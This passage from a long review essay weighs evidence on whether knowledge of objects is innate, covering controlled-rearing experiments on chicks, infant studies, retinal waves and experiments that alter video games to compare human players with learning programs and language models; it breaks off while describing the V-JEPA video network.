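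Finally, the views differ on whether priors help or hinder learning. Marcus and Lake expect human-like priors to make machines more flexible, while Sutton expects built-in knowledge to hold them back in the long run. Priors can hinder people too. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes an experiment in which children and adults had to work out whether single blocks or only combinations of blocks made a machine go. Both groups initially thought combinations were less likely. They did equally well when the evidence pointed to single blocks, but the children did substantially better when it pointed to combinations. The researchers found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru.

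## Whether knowledge of objects comes before experience

Tests on human infants can't show by themselves whether knowledge of objects comes before experience, because most of the infants already have months of experience. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) tested for object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when out of sight. They found that infants looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a box hidden behind it. But a five-month-old has had plenty of chances to see things disappear behind other things and come back.

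Newborn babies have had less time to learn than older ones, but they see poorly and can do little that an experimenter can measure. It would also be unethical to keep a baby alone in the dark until a test. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, recommend using animals that walk and feed themselves soon after birth or hatching. Chicks suit this work better than rats or mice, whose visual cortex doesn't mature normally in the dark.

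In controlled rearing, experimenters determine everything an animal sees from its first moment of vision. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally their mother, and follow it. If that object is a red shape on a monitor, the chick follows the shape. When the shape disappears, the chick's movements show where it is searching.

### Chicks that had never seen anything hidden

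In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and, wearing night-vision goggles, carried them to separate chambers. Each chamber had a monitor at each end and contained no solid, movable objects. The researchers fed the chicks grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does.

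For four days, eight chicks saw a single red object moving around an otherwise empty virtual room, where nothing ever hid it. From the fifth day, a chick could start a trial by walking up to the object. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. In other trials, one of the screens slid in front of the object and then returned to its place with the object hidden behind it. A chick could find the object only by working out that it had moved with the screen. The chicks completed an average of 1,351 trials each.

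In the first minute of searching, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved. The preference was weak by the second minute. These chicks had never seen anything come out from behind anything else, so they can't have learned from such events that hidden objects persist.

A chick could have passed the sliding-screen trials by following whatever had moved last, but not by going to where it had last seen the object, which was the middle of the room. An experiment in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (Chiandetti and Vallortigara, 2011) is harder to explain with a rule like that. The chicks first got used to rejoining a small object that had moved behind one of two identical screens. Then, after the object had disappeared, they faced two screens of different height, width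 or slant, only one of which could have hidden it. They consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object. So they seem to remember something about the object's size as well as where it went.

### Chicks raised with teleporting objects

These results don't show whether chicks would still have this expectation if they were raised in a world where it was false. In their second experiment, Wood and Ullman's group raised four chicks in such a world. The object moved behind one of two screens, and when the screens dropped, up to 20 seconds later, it was always where the other screen had been. Four more chicks saw the same events, except that the object was always where it had gone. Both worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events over four days. The screens stayed up during the tests, so the chicks got no further evidence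 about where the object would be.

In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the screen that the object had moved behind, including four that had never seen it reappear there. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. In Bayesian terms, it behaves like a prior so strong that thousands of observations hardly change it. The researchers speculate that it forms during a critical period, after which some parts of the brain stop changing in response to experience.

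The chicks averaged 1,661 trials each, so their individual preferences are unlikely to be flukes, but four chicks is a very small sample. If half of all chicks could learn the teleporting rule, a sample of four would still have a 1-in-16 chance of including none of them. This experiment also had no sliding-screen trials, so a habit of searching where the object was last visible would explain the result. The experiment shows that some inborn tendency is hard to change, but the case for calling that tendency an expectation about hidden objects depends on the earlier experiments.

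The chicks might also have failed to learn the teleporting rule because they are poor at learning arbitrary rules of any kind. Some evidence supports this.

### Chicks as statistical learners

Many psychologists think infants build their knowledge of the world through statistical learning, which means learning which things occur together or follow one another. In 2016 Santolin and colleagues reported that newborn chicks could do this with a sequence of shapes. Wood, Johnson and Wood tried to reproduce the finding in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability* (2019). They preregistered their plan so that they couldn't adjust their analysis after seeing the results.

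Twelve chicks spent their first week watching four shapes appear one at a time. For half of the chicks, a cross always followed a triangle and an X always followed a circle. After a cross or an X, the next shape was equally likely to be a triangle or a circle. The other chicks saw different shapes in a sequence with the same structure. In the second week, each chick could stand near the sequence it had watched or near the same shapes in a different order.

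The chicks had learned the shapes but apparently not the order. They spent 49.4% of their time by the familiar order, and none of the twelve had a reliable preference. When the alternative was a set of new shapes, they spent 65.2% of their time by the familiar ones, and eight of the twelve had a reliable preference.

The chicks may have noticed the order without caring about it, since the experiment measured only which monitor they preferred. It also differed from the original in that its chicks watched the shapes for a week instead of two hours. But it collected 5,600 minutes of test data per chick, compared with six minutes in the experiment by Santolin's group. Taken together, the new results were about four times as probable if the chicks had no preference as if they had one, which is moderate evidence that they had none.

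This counts against one empiricist account, in which newborns first learn which sights follow which and then build their idea of objects from those sequences. Human infants don't seem to learn such sequences until about five months, although newborns pick up some simpler regularities. This is weaker evidence against empiricism in general, because infants could learn other things from what they see, such as how smoothly things move.

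The result also weakens the teleporting experiment as evidence for an unusually rigid prior. If chicks seldom learn arbitrary sequences, their failure to learn this one isn't surprising. But poor learning can't explain why they preferred the natural screen, since chicks with no expectation or habit would have divided their time evenly. A useful control would be to teach chicks a rule that is just as arbitrary but doesn't conflict with object permanence. If they learned that rule and still failed to learn the teleporting one, the case for a special prior about objects would be much stronger.

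### The experience that chicks still need

The chicks in these experiments had some visual experience before their first test. They had spent four days watching an object that moved smoothly whenever it was visible. In *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) found, like the later study, that chicks developed object permanence without ever seeing one object hide another. But chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place did not develop it.

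Only the visible jumps made a difference. Prasad and colleagues think this suggests that watching smooth motion helps object permanence develop, as some theories of learning predict. But chicks may not need to learn object permanence, and unusual visual experience may disrupt it, much as darkness disrupts a rat's visual cortex. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing chicks the first time they see an object might, but a chick that hasn't imprinted on an object has little reason to search for a hidden one.

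Recognising objects depends on experience too. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a virtual object that had surfaces learned to recognise it, but chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object did not.

The evidence therefore shows that chicks expect hidden objects to persist before they have seen any object hidden, but nobody has shown that they expect this before they have seen any object at all. Spelke's definition of "innate" requires a system to work on the first informative encounter with the things it represents. If those things are hidden objects, the chicks meet the definition. If they are objects in general, the evidence doesn't show that the chicks meet it, because they had four days of experience with objects before the test.

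Some biases do appear without relevant experience. Versace and Vallortigara review experiments in which chicks with no relevant visual experience approached face-like patterns, dots that moved like the joints of a walking animal, and objects that started moving by themselves. Human newborns prefer to look at the same kinds of things. Versace's laboratory reported in 2023 that newly hatched chicks also prefer things that move upwards, against gravity, which living things do more often than nonliving ones. These preferences probably help a chick find its mother. But they direct attention and involve no prediction about what an object will do next, so empiricists who accept an inborn attraction to faces can accept them too.

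Chicks' understanding of objects also has gaps. Two-day-olds pass some tests with completely hidden objects, according to the review *Thinking chickens*, but chicks have more trouble using the direction a ball was moving before it disappeared to predict where it will come to rest. A physics engine like the one Ullman and Tenenbaum propose for infants should make that prediction easy.

### How well the infant findings hold up

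A simple attraction to novelty can't explain Baillargeon and colleagues' swinging-screen result, because the impossible event repeated a full swing the infants had already watched until they lost interest. Critics can still attribute the result to a preference for the familiar, because infants sometimes prefer a display they haven't finished taking in.

In *Perception of Object Persistence*, Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015) propose a more serious alternative, that infants perceive an object's persistence instead of reasoning about it from innate knowledge, and that the youngest infants need several cues at once to do so. Some of the support comes from *Infants' Perception of Object Trajectories*, in which Johnson, Bremner and colleagues (2003) showed infants an object that passed out of sight and reappeared. Two-month-olds gave little sign of seeing a single continuous path. Four-month-olds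 saw one if the object disappeared only briefly, and by six months the ability was more robust.

This gradual improvement counts against Spelke's view, since a system that works from the first encounter shouldn't need six months to develop. But the infants' eyes and brains were also maturing, so the improvement doesn't show that they learned to see continuous paths.

Infants don't retrieve hidden objects until about eight months, and Meltzoff and Moore (1998) describe two ways to explain the delay. Younger infants may know where the object is but be unable to use that knowledge to guide their hands, or looking times may measure something simpler than knowledge. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) answers that experiments on infants' reaching support all the findings about objects that she relies on. The chick experiments are also a good answer to doubts about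 looking times, because the chicks walk to the hidden object.

Some famous findings about infants have replicated poorly when many laboratories repeated the experiments together. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who had helped another up a hill to one who had got in its way. The ManyBabies network repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that the researchers tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months and could include 567 of them in the analysis. About 49% of those preferred the helper, as expected by chance. The preference may be weaker than Hamlin's group estimated, appear later, or not exist.

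That failure counts against the idea of an inborn moral sense, but Spelke had never included one among her core systems. She thinks infants learn to judge helpers, partly because the same push up a hill can be an act of kindness or a way of clearing the path, and infants can't tell the two apart by core knowledge alone. The failure doesn't bear directly on solidity or number, but it shows how much a well-known result from one laboratory can shrink in a large sample. The central findings about objects deserve the same kind of test.

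### Learning before birth

Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object to the word "innate". They argue that every ability develops through an interaction between genes and surroundings that begins at conception, and that calling an ability innate makes it seem unnecessary to find out how it developed. They define learning as any functional change that results from experience, so by their definition it starts in the embryo. They also argue that raising an animal without a particular experience shows at most that an ability doesn't depend on that experience. The ability might still depend on another experience that the experimenters left in place.

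Their point about deprivation experiments is correct, and the visibly jumping objects illustrate it well. Chicks didn't need to see objects being hidden, but seeing objects move smoothly, which earlier experimenters had still allowed, mattered.

The definition is less convincing. Spelke replies that a fall can change how someone thinks, but the resulting concussion isn't learning. She also objects to treating every source of stimulation as potentially crucial until someone rules it out. No experiment could rule out every source, since an animal's own heartbeat is one and the animal can't be tested without it. She prefers to test a claim against reasonable alternatives, as the chick experiments did when they tested whether chicks learn object permanence by watching things disappear and return.

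The psychologist Vincent Reid points out in *The key to understanding core knowledge resides in the fetus* (2024) that human learning is well under way in the last three months of pregnancy. The melody of newborns' cries already reflects the language they heard in the womb. Ultrasound has also shown fetuses moving their eyes to follow a light on the mother's abdomen, so they might learn something about moving objects before birth. Spelke doubts that light from outside contributes much, because rats and chicks kept in darkness perceive the world at least as well as human newborns do. She guesses that experience does shape the fetal brain, but that the brain itself generates the most important part of that experience.

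### Practice before the eyes open

Animals generate something like visual experience before they can see. Bursts of activity spread across the retina in waves and travel on to the brain. Ge and colleagues studied these waves in newborn mice in 2021. For the first days after birth, the waves move across the retina in random directions, as Williams describes in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*, but shortly before the eyes open they start flowing consistently in one direction. This pattern resembles optic flow, the way a scene streams past an animal as it moves. It appeared after the mice were born, although writers sometimes describe it as happening in the womb. The waves that mice have before birth are more diffuse, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*.

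The waves affect how vision develops. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* describes mice that lacked the normal waves during their first week because of a genetic change. Their retinal cells almost entirely lost the ability to distinguish directions of horizontal motion. Mice with normal waves but no visual experience developed that ability normally. How the waves contribute to it is unknown. The later, directional waves looked normal in the altered mice, so those waves can't be enough to produce it.

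Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, showed how a brain could learn from such activity. They simulated retinal waves and applied a general learning rule that extracts slowly changing features. The rule produced units that responded much like certain cells in the visual cortex, although nobody had programmed in those responses and the system had never received an image of the world.

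Structure that arises this way is hard to classify as learned or innate. The title of another paper, *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, combines both ideas. Connections change in response to activity, possibly by the same rules that operate later in life, so Moore and Lewkowicz would call it learning. But the waves give the animal no information about its surroundings, and any resemblance they have to the outside world is due to evolution. The result is therefore innate by Spelke's definition, which is more useful for deciding what an animal must find out for itself.

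Such practice would require little genetic information, because the genome would only have to specify the waves and a rule for learning from them. Wood and Ullman's group suggest that artificial networks might learn more efficiently after a similar "prenatal" phase.

Retinal waves also occur in chicks, and the group thinks they may explain object permanence, since each wave is a connected patch of activity that travels along an unbroken path. This is still a guess. Waves don't pass behind one another and reappear, so a system trained on them would have to extend what it had learned about visible motion to things it can't see. The chicks could also have learned object permanence from the smooth objects they watched.

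### From chicks to children

A chick that loses track of its mother could die, so evolution may have given chicks inborn knowledge of hidden objects that human infants don't need. Wood and Ullman's group say it is still unknown whether their result extends to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly.

The evidence for a link between chicks and humans is mixed. Newborns of both species prefer faces, living movement and things that move by themselves, which suggests that some of the underlying mechanisms are the same or at least do the same job. *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks* (Regolin and Vallortigara, 1995) found that chicks can also recognise partly hidden objects. Human newborns manage something similar only under special conditions, such as when a partly hidden rod moves in strobe-like jumps. Two-month-old infants do poorly with the kind of hidden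 path that chicks seem to handle in their first week.

Controlled rearing occasionally has a natural counterpart in humans. Versace and Vallortigara cite children aged 8 to 16 who gained their sight after being blind from early in life. As soon as the children could see, they experienced two well-known illusions in which lines of equal length look unequal. So adults' susceptibility to these illusions need not come from years of seeing. But the children had spent those years handling objects, so a similar test of object permanence would provide little evidence about what they knew at birth.

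Chicks develop object permanence without watching objects disappear and return, which refutes the general empiricist argument that such an abstract expectation could only come from that experience. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't establish, that the same is true of humans, especially if the expectation grows out of something as widespread as retinal waves. For most of Spelke's other claims about infants' knowledge of objects, such as the claim that they know people and inanimate things start to move differently, the comparable experiments on chicks test only what the chicks prefer to approach.

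## What people bring to an unfamiliar video game

To study which expectations adults rely on when they learn something new within minutes, researchers can alter a video game and measure how much the change slows players down. Experiments on chicks and infants can't show this.

Dubey and colleagues did this with a platform game they wrote for the web browser. The player steers a small figure across platforms and up ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Anyone who touches a hazard or falls off the lowest platform has to start again. Most of the altered versions change only the pictures, and the shortest route to the door is the same in all of them.

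The researchers recruited a separate group of 120 players online for each version and paid each player a dollar for finishing. The players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as fast as they could. They had at most 30 minutes.

| Version | What was different | Minutes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (Starting point) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meanings hidden | Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
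| Meanings reversed | Coins and ice cream in place of hazards, hazards in place of the key and door, fire in place of ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden too | Plain blocks again, among decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Affordances hidden | Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Similarity hidden too | The same, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
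| Odd ladders | Normal-looking ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Gravity turned | The whole screen rotated by 90 degrees | About 3 | More than in the original |
| Keys reversed | Arrow keys with the opposite effects | About 3 | More than in the original |
| All four visual cues hidden | No recognisable objects, meanings, affordances or similarities | About 20 | About 40 |

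In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. So people had used the pictures to work out the goal and the order of the steps. Players took almost two minutes longer with misleading pictures than with uninformative ones.

A plain block still stands out from an empty platform, and players treated such blocks as places worth visiting. The decoys removed that clue because most of the blocks now did nothing.

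In the version without affordances, players could recognise the key and the door but couldn't see where they could stand or climb. They were slow at first, but once they had learned what one texture did, they could look for it elsewhere, and they climbed quickly. When every platform and ladder had its own texture, players had to rely on trial and error all the way to the top.

With all four visual cues hidden, people moved around almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25. If the slowest players were the ones who quit, the 20-minute average is too low. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds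 of times.

### The same changes for a machine

Hiding a cue usually makes the screen busier, which might slow down any learner, whatever it expects. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program on similarly altered games. None of their programs could finish the large game, so they used the smaller one that people had finished in about 3,000 actions. When they redrew that game to hide its meanings and affordances, another forty people needed about 6,500 actions.

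The program was curiosity-driven, meaning it received a reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. It needed about 4 million actions to finish either version. A standard reinforcement-learning method without this reward didn't come close to finishing in 10 million steps.

The researchers then hid each cue separately. The program did about equally well without meanings, objects or affordances, but without similarity it needed nearly twice as many actions. They attributed this to convolution, which processes matching patterns the same way. If they are right, the program had one of the players' expectations built into its architecture.

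This control is weaker than it looks. For each version, the researchers averaged five successful runs, so a change that made the program fail more often wouldn't show up. Five runs are also too few to detect a modest difference. A screen that is no harder for a network may still be harder for a person, who has to remember which of dozens of coloured blocks they have already tried. The control therefore makes it unlikely that the altered games were harder for every learner, but doesn't rule out that some of them overloaded human attention or memory.

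### Whether objects come first

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important expectation is that visibly distinct things are worth exploring. They rank similarity second, above meanings and affordances. This ranking follows the total times, which aren't a fair basis for it because some versions of the game hid more than one cue. The version with decoys also hid meanings, and the version without similarity also hid affordances. To find what each cue contributed, one has to compare each version with the one it was built on.

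| Cue | Minutes before and after hiding it | Minutes added | Ratio of times | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4.3 → 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Affordances | 1.8 → 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Similarity | 4.7 → 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Meanings | 1.8 → 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

Objects still rank first in minutes added, but only by half a minute, and all four cues are less than a minute apart. The researchers tested whether whole versions of the game differed, not whether one increase was larger than another. When the increases are measured as ratios, the order becomes affordances, meanings, objects, similarity. Similarity also ranks last in deaths added.

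The data don't clearly show whether hiding a cue adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies it. If it adds a fixed amount, players with all four cues hidden should take 1.8 + 3.4 + 2.9 + 2.9 + 2.5 = 13.5 minutes. If it multiplies the time, they should take about 32.5 minutes. They averaged about 20 minutes, but the 30-minute limit and the players who quit would both tend to lower that average.

A more basic problem with any such ranking is that how much hiding a cue hurts players depends on the game and on how the designers hide the cue. More decoys would have made objects look more important, and a game with only one ladder would have made similarity look less important. The experiment does show that people use all of these cues, and that losing all of them at once is far worse than losing any one or two.

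The "object" expectation in this ranking is also much narrower than Spelke's. It is the expectation that things which stand out are worth visiting, and it doesn't include cohesion, solidity or continuity. The platforms also stayed solid in every version, including the hardest. The experiment therefore hardly tests the principles that Spelke thinks are innate. The rotated game comes closest to testing intuitive physics. It took players a little over a minute longer, but they also had to read all the pictures sideways.

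### The match with infant development

Dubey and colleagues noticed that their ranking follows the order in which infants acquire these abilities. Infants expect objects to move as connected, bounded wholes by about two months, and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months. They cannot tell a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months, and they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately at 18 to 24 months. The researchers suggest that the earlier an expectation appears, the more it matters in adult problem-solving.

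The match is suggestive at best. With four cues, a random ranking would put objects first and similarity second one time in twelve. The ranking by ratios doesn't match the infants' order at all. The ages also depend on the test, since infants often pass a looking-time test months before they can act on the same knowledge.

Even a perfect match between how early an expectation appears in life and how much players rely on it would be consistent with both nativist and empiricist accounts. A nativist could say that the earliest expectations are inborn and that later learning builds on them. An empiricist could say that people rely most on what they have practised longest. The adult players had certainly learned some of what they knew, such as that keys open doors, and the experiment can't show how much of the rest was inborn.

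### How fast people learn Atari games

Dubey and colleagues designed their game for the experiment. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded how quickly people learn commercial games. They asked 127 people to play an unfamiliar Atari game for at least 15 minutes. They chose two games that people eventually play better than a deep network, Frostbite and Venture, and two that the network plays better, Amidar and Stargunner.

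People beat random play within a minute. In all four games, they took only a few minutes to pass the scores the network had reached after 46 and 115 hours. On Frostbite and Venture, they also passed its 920-hour score. In every game except Amidar, they reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester within 15 minutes. The comparison with the tester slightly favors them, because the learning curves show each person's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over many games.

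The researchers then tested what helps people learn Frostbite. One group played a version in which the birds, fish, crabs and clams were blurred into unrecognizable shapes. In their first game, these players averaged 417 points, compared with 356 for people who saw the normal screen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A group that had read the game's instruction manual averaged 1,848 points. Another group, which had watched a fairly good player for a minute and a half, averaged 1,144, roughly what people otherwise reach after five minutes of practice.

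Tsividis and colleagues take this as evidence that people quickly build a model of how a game works, and that anything that helps them build it helps them learn faster. The manual matters to their argument because people who had only watched someone else play might have just copied the moves.

The blurring result seems to conflict with the experiment by Dubey's group, in which hiding what objects meant more than doubled the time people took. One reason for the difference is that the water, ice floes and igloos in Frostbite stayed recognisable, so blurring removed much less information. Another is that the meanings it did remove were of little use. A bird in Frostbite can push a person around, which nobody would guess from knowing about real birds, whereas the key and door in the platform game work like real ones. Knowledge of particular things therefore helps to the extent that those things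 behave in the game as they do in life. The blurring experiment could also have missed a sizeable effect, because its estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval for normal play of 167 to 545 points.

People also vary widely around the average. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median player, working from experience alone, solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. One game requires players to test systematically what happens when different objects touch. A quarter of the players did this about as efficiently as a computer model that chooses experiments for the information they will give, while 40% made little progress. Adults presumably share whatever core knowledge there is, so core knowledge alone doesn't make someone a good experimenter.

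### Children in new games

It is hard to use complicated video games to find out what is inborn, because the children who have had the least time to learn how games work are too young to play them. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared children, adults and learning programs in Crafter, a simple game similar to the building game Minecraft. They recruited children from the age of six, but the game was too hard for the youngest, so they analysed only the 26 who were at least eight.

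The players had up to 20 minutes and no stated goal. The researchers scored them on how many of the game's achievements they discovered, such as making a tool that first requires wood and a table, and on how much of the map they visited. Adults did better than children on every score except one for breadth. The programs needed more than 100 times as much interaction with the game to reach similar scores, even though they received a list of what was in each square and didn't have to interpret pictures.

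Most of the players had played video games before (92% of the children and 79% of the adults). More of the children had played Minecraft (77%, compared with 54% of the adults), so experience with Minecraft doesn't explain why the adults did better. Patience might, because far more of the children stopped early, including some who were making rapid progress.

Children who often stated a goal aloud, such as needing to find meat, tended to unlock more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). This result concerns how children explore rather than what they know. It comes from only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call it preliminary.

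Younger children can manage simpler tasks. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) let children wander through a three-dimensional maze built with software that DeepMind uses to train AI programs. The children then looked for a sweet in a second maze with the same layout. Those who had explored most, seeing up to 71% of the first maze, found the sweet in 66 steps on average, while those who had seen only about 22% needed 95.

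The children's choices were consistent with a systematic strategy 96% of the time when they were searching for the sweet and 90% of the time when they were just exploring. The strategy was to follow a path to its end, then go back to the last turning not yet taken. Kosoy and colleagues were still collecting data, and they predicted, but had not yet shown, that most learning programs would explore less systematically. The children who explored more may also have been better with the controller. If the pattern holds up, it suggests that children bring a method of searching to a new place as well as expectations about what is in it. An empiricist could accept an inborn search method more easily than inborn knowledge of objects.

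### Altered games for AI models

Altering a game can also reveal what a machine has learned. In the Atari game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so a program can play well by tracking that paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the computer's paddle stays still while the ball approaches the player. This version is no harder, but a program that relies on that paddle can no longer play well.

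One study compared about 130 people with trained networks on 15 games, each altered in one way. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in the altered version the cars don't move. People scored higher on 13 of the altered games than on the originals. The networks mostly did much worse, and even the most robust one lost more than half its score on ten games. Programs given a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour, and one type lost less than 30% on nine games, but most changes to the rules or layout still lowered their scores sharply. These results support the view that representing objects helps a learner generalise, but they also show that it isn't enough on its own.

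The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because part of what Blüml and colleagues measured is the benefit of being able to keep learning. After about half an hour on the original game, the people played the altered one for 15 minutes and could learn as they went. The networks couldn't learn anything after their training had ended.

A cleaner test is to give a learning program prior knowledge from another source. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program with help from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. The program stores its past experience and practises on it repeatedly. The vision-language model scores short clips of that experience for signs of meaningful progress, such as picking up a key, and the program practises more on the high-scoring clips. Across several tasks, this reduced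 the experience it needed by 35–55%.

The researchers then used the method of Dubey's group. In a game with a key and a door, they swapped the pictures of important objects, so that traps looked like goals, or replaced the objects with random textures. Only the vision-language model saw the changed pictures. Both changes slowed learning, and with random textures the program did no better than a standard method without such guidance.

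This design avoids the main weakness of the human experiment because the learning program received the same input throughout. A busier screen can't have confused it, so the loss must come from worse guidance. That guidance came from a prior that the vision-language model had learned from pictures and text. A learned prior can therefore produce the same pattern seen in people, who learn quickly when things look familiar and more slowly when they don't. This means the pattern isn't evidence that human players' priors are inborn.

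### Changing the names

Renaming the things in a game is the equivalent, for a language model, of redrawing it. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them to work out the position after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the position exactly right 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings of letters and digits, 58% with labels like "term1", and 52% with unrelated everyday words such as "chair" and "forest". All four models did worst with the everyday words, so misleading meanings hurt them more than having no meaning at all, much as with the players who saw ice cream where there were spikes.

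The models also filled in rules that common sense would suggest. The written rules of a farming game omit two of these, so players who buy or grow one kind of goods lose any other kinds they hold. The models wrongly predicted that players would keep those goods, as they would in a real market.

It is hard to remove a model's prior without causing other problems. *Lomekwi* (2026) describes a game about discovering tools in which every object had a nonsense name, such as "mifkand". A Claude model invented a fantasy story, with magic items that didn't exist in the game. Replacing the names with random strings stopped the inventions, but the model then lost track of what it was holding. The human experiment may have had the same problem, since a screen full of meaningless blocks is also hard to remember.

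Renaming may also fail to hide a game's identity. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of noughts and crosses about as well as the ordinary game, and often recognised it from the rules alone.

Unfamiliar games make a better comparison with people. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 adults learning games written in the same kind of language as EMPA's games. The adults saw only coloured squares and symbols, and won 75% of the levels. Eight reasoning models, which are language models that write out their thinking before they act, played from text descriptions of each object's colour and position. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while deep reinforcement learning needed orders of magnitude more. The most successful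 model won 65% of the levels.

People made better use of what they had learned than the models did. After winning a level once, people typically needed 32 steps to win it again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours, even after describing a shorter one.

People had a minute for each level, whereas the models had no time limit on their moves and were given general hints about how such games work. Models have done much worse when they had to play from the screen. In *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), the best models completed 0.48% of a set of commercial games from the 1990s, partly because the action had moved on by the time they responded. In *AI GameStore* (2026), leading models of early 2026 scored below 10% of the human level across 100 games. Both results are now old for this field,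 and the scores depend on seeing and reacting quickly as well as on learning the rules.

The reasoning models had only colours and positions, so they couldn't have relied on what the objects looked like. Whatever made them fast must have been more abstract, such as an expectation that things of the same colour behave alike or that an obstacle has some way round it. Botos and colleagues say they can't tell what the models learned from their training text, which may have described similar games. Either way, the models learned their useful expectations, though from far more language than any child will hear or read.

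## Whether a network can learn to see the world from a child's experience

Researchers can test the empiricist claim fairly directly by training a network on video from cameras worn on children's heads, then checking whether it learns what infants know about objects and physics. The network starts with random connections, so any ability it ends up with must come from the video or from the design of the network and its training.

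### What the cameras record

The two main video collections are SAYCam and BabyView. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) describes SAYCam as 472 hours of video from three children, who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView, which *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) calls the largest collection of its kind, has grown to 868 hours from 34 children. At ten waking hours a day, 868 hours is about three months of one child's life.

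A head camera records roughly what a child is looking at. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture.

Networks can learn to recognise things from this kind of video. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes networks that learned from SAYCam without labels, and a test set of frames in 26 categories from one child's recordings. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake later reported that such networks could learn useful visual categories without strong built-in biases. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues showed that a network given one child's video and the words spoken in it could learn to match many of those words to pictures.

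Aw and colleagues point out that these networks still do much worse than similar ones trained on curated photographs. Recognising a category such as *car* also differs from the knowledge Spelke thinks is innate, which is about how any object behaves. Testing a network for that knowledge takes a different method.

### Measuring a network's surprise

DeepMind tested its PLATO network with a method taken from looking-time experiments. The network predicts each frame of a video, and its "surprise" is the size of its errors. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, made impossible videos by splicing possible ones together. In one, a ball might roll behind one pillar and come out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. The possible and impossible videos contained the same frames and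 the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so only longer sequences could distinguish them.

After training on just 28 hours of video, PLATO made larger errors on the impossible videos for all five principles in the test, including solidity and continuity. But the researchers supplied information about which pixels belonged to each object and how to match objects from one frame to the next. Comparison networks that represented each scene as a whole did no better than chance, even one with about four million more parameters. So a learner that already divides the world into objects can quickly learn how they behave, but the experiment doesn't show where that division comes from.

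V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, gets no such help. During training, the researchers hide a block of the picture for the whole clip. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the video into a more abstract description, and another, the predictor, uses the rest of the clip to work out the description of the hidden block rather than its pixels. The description can leave out unpredictable details, which don't help with the task.

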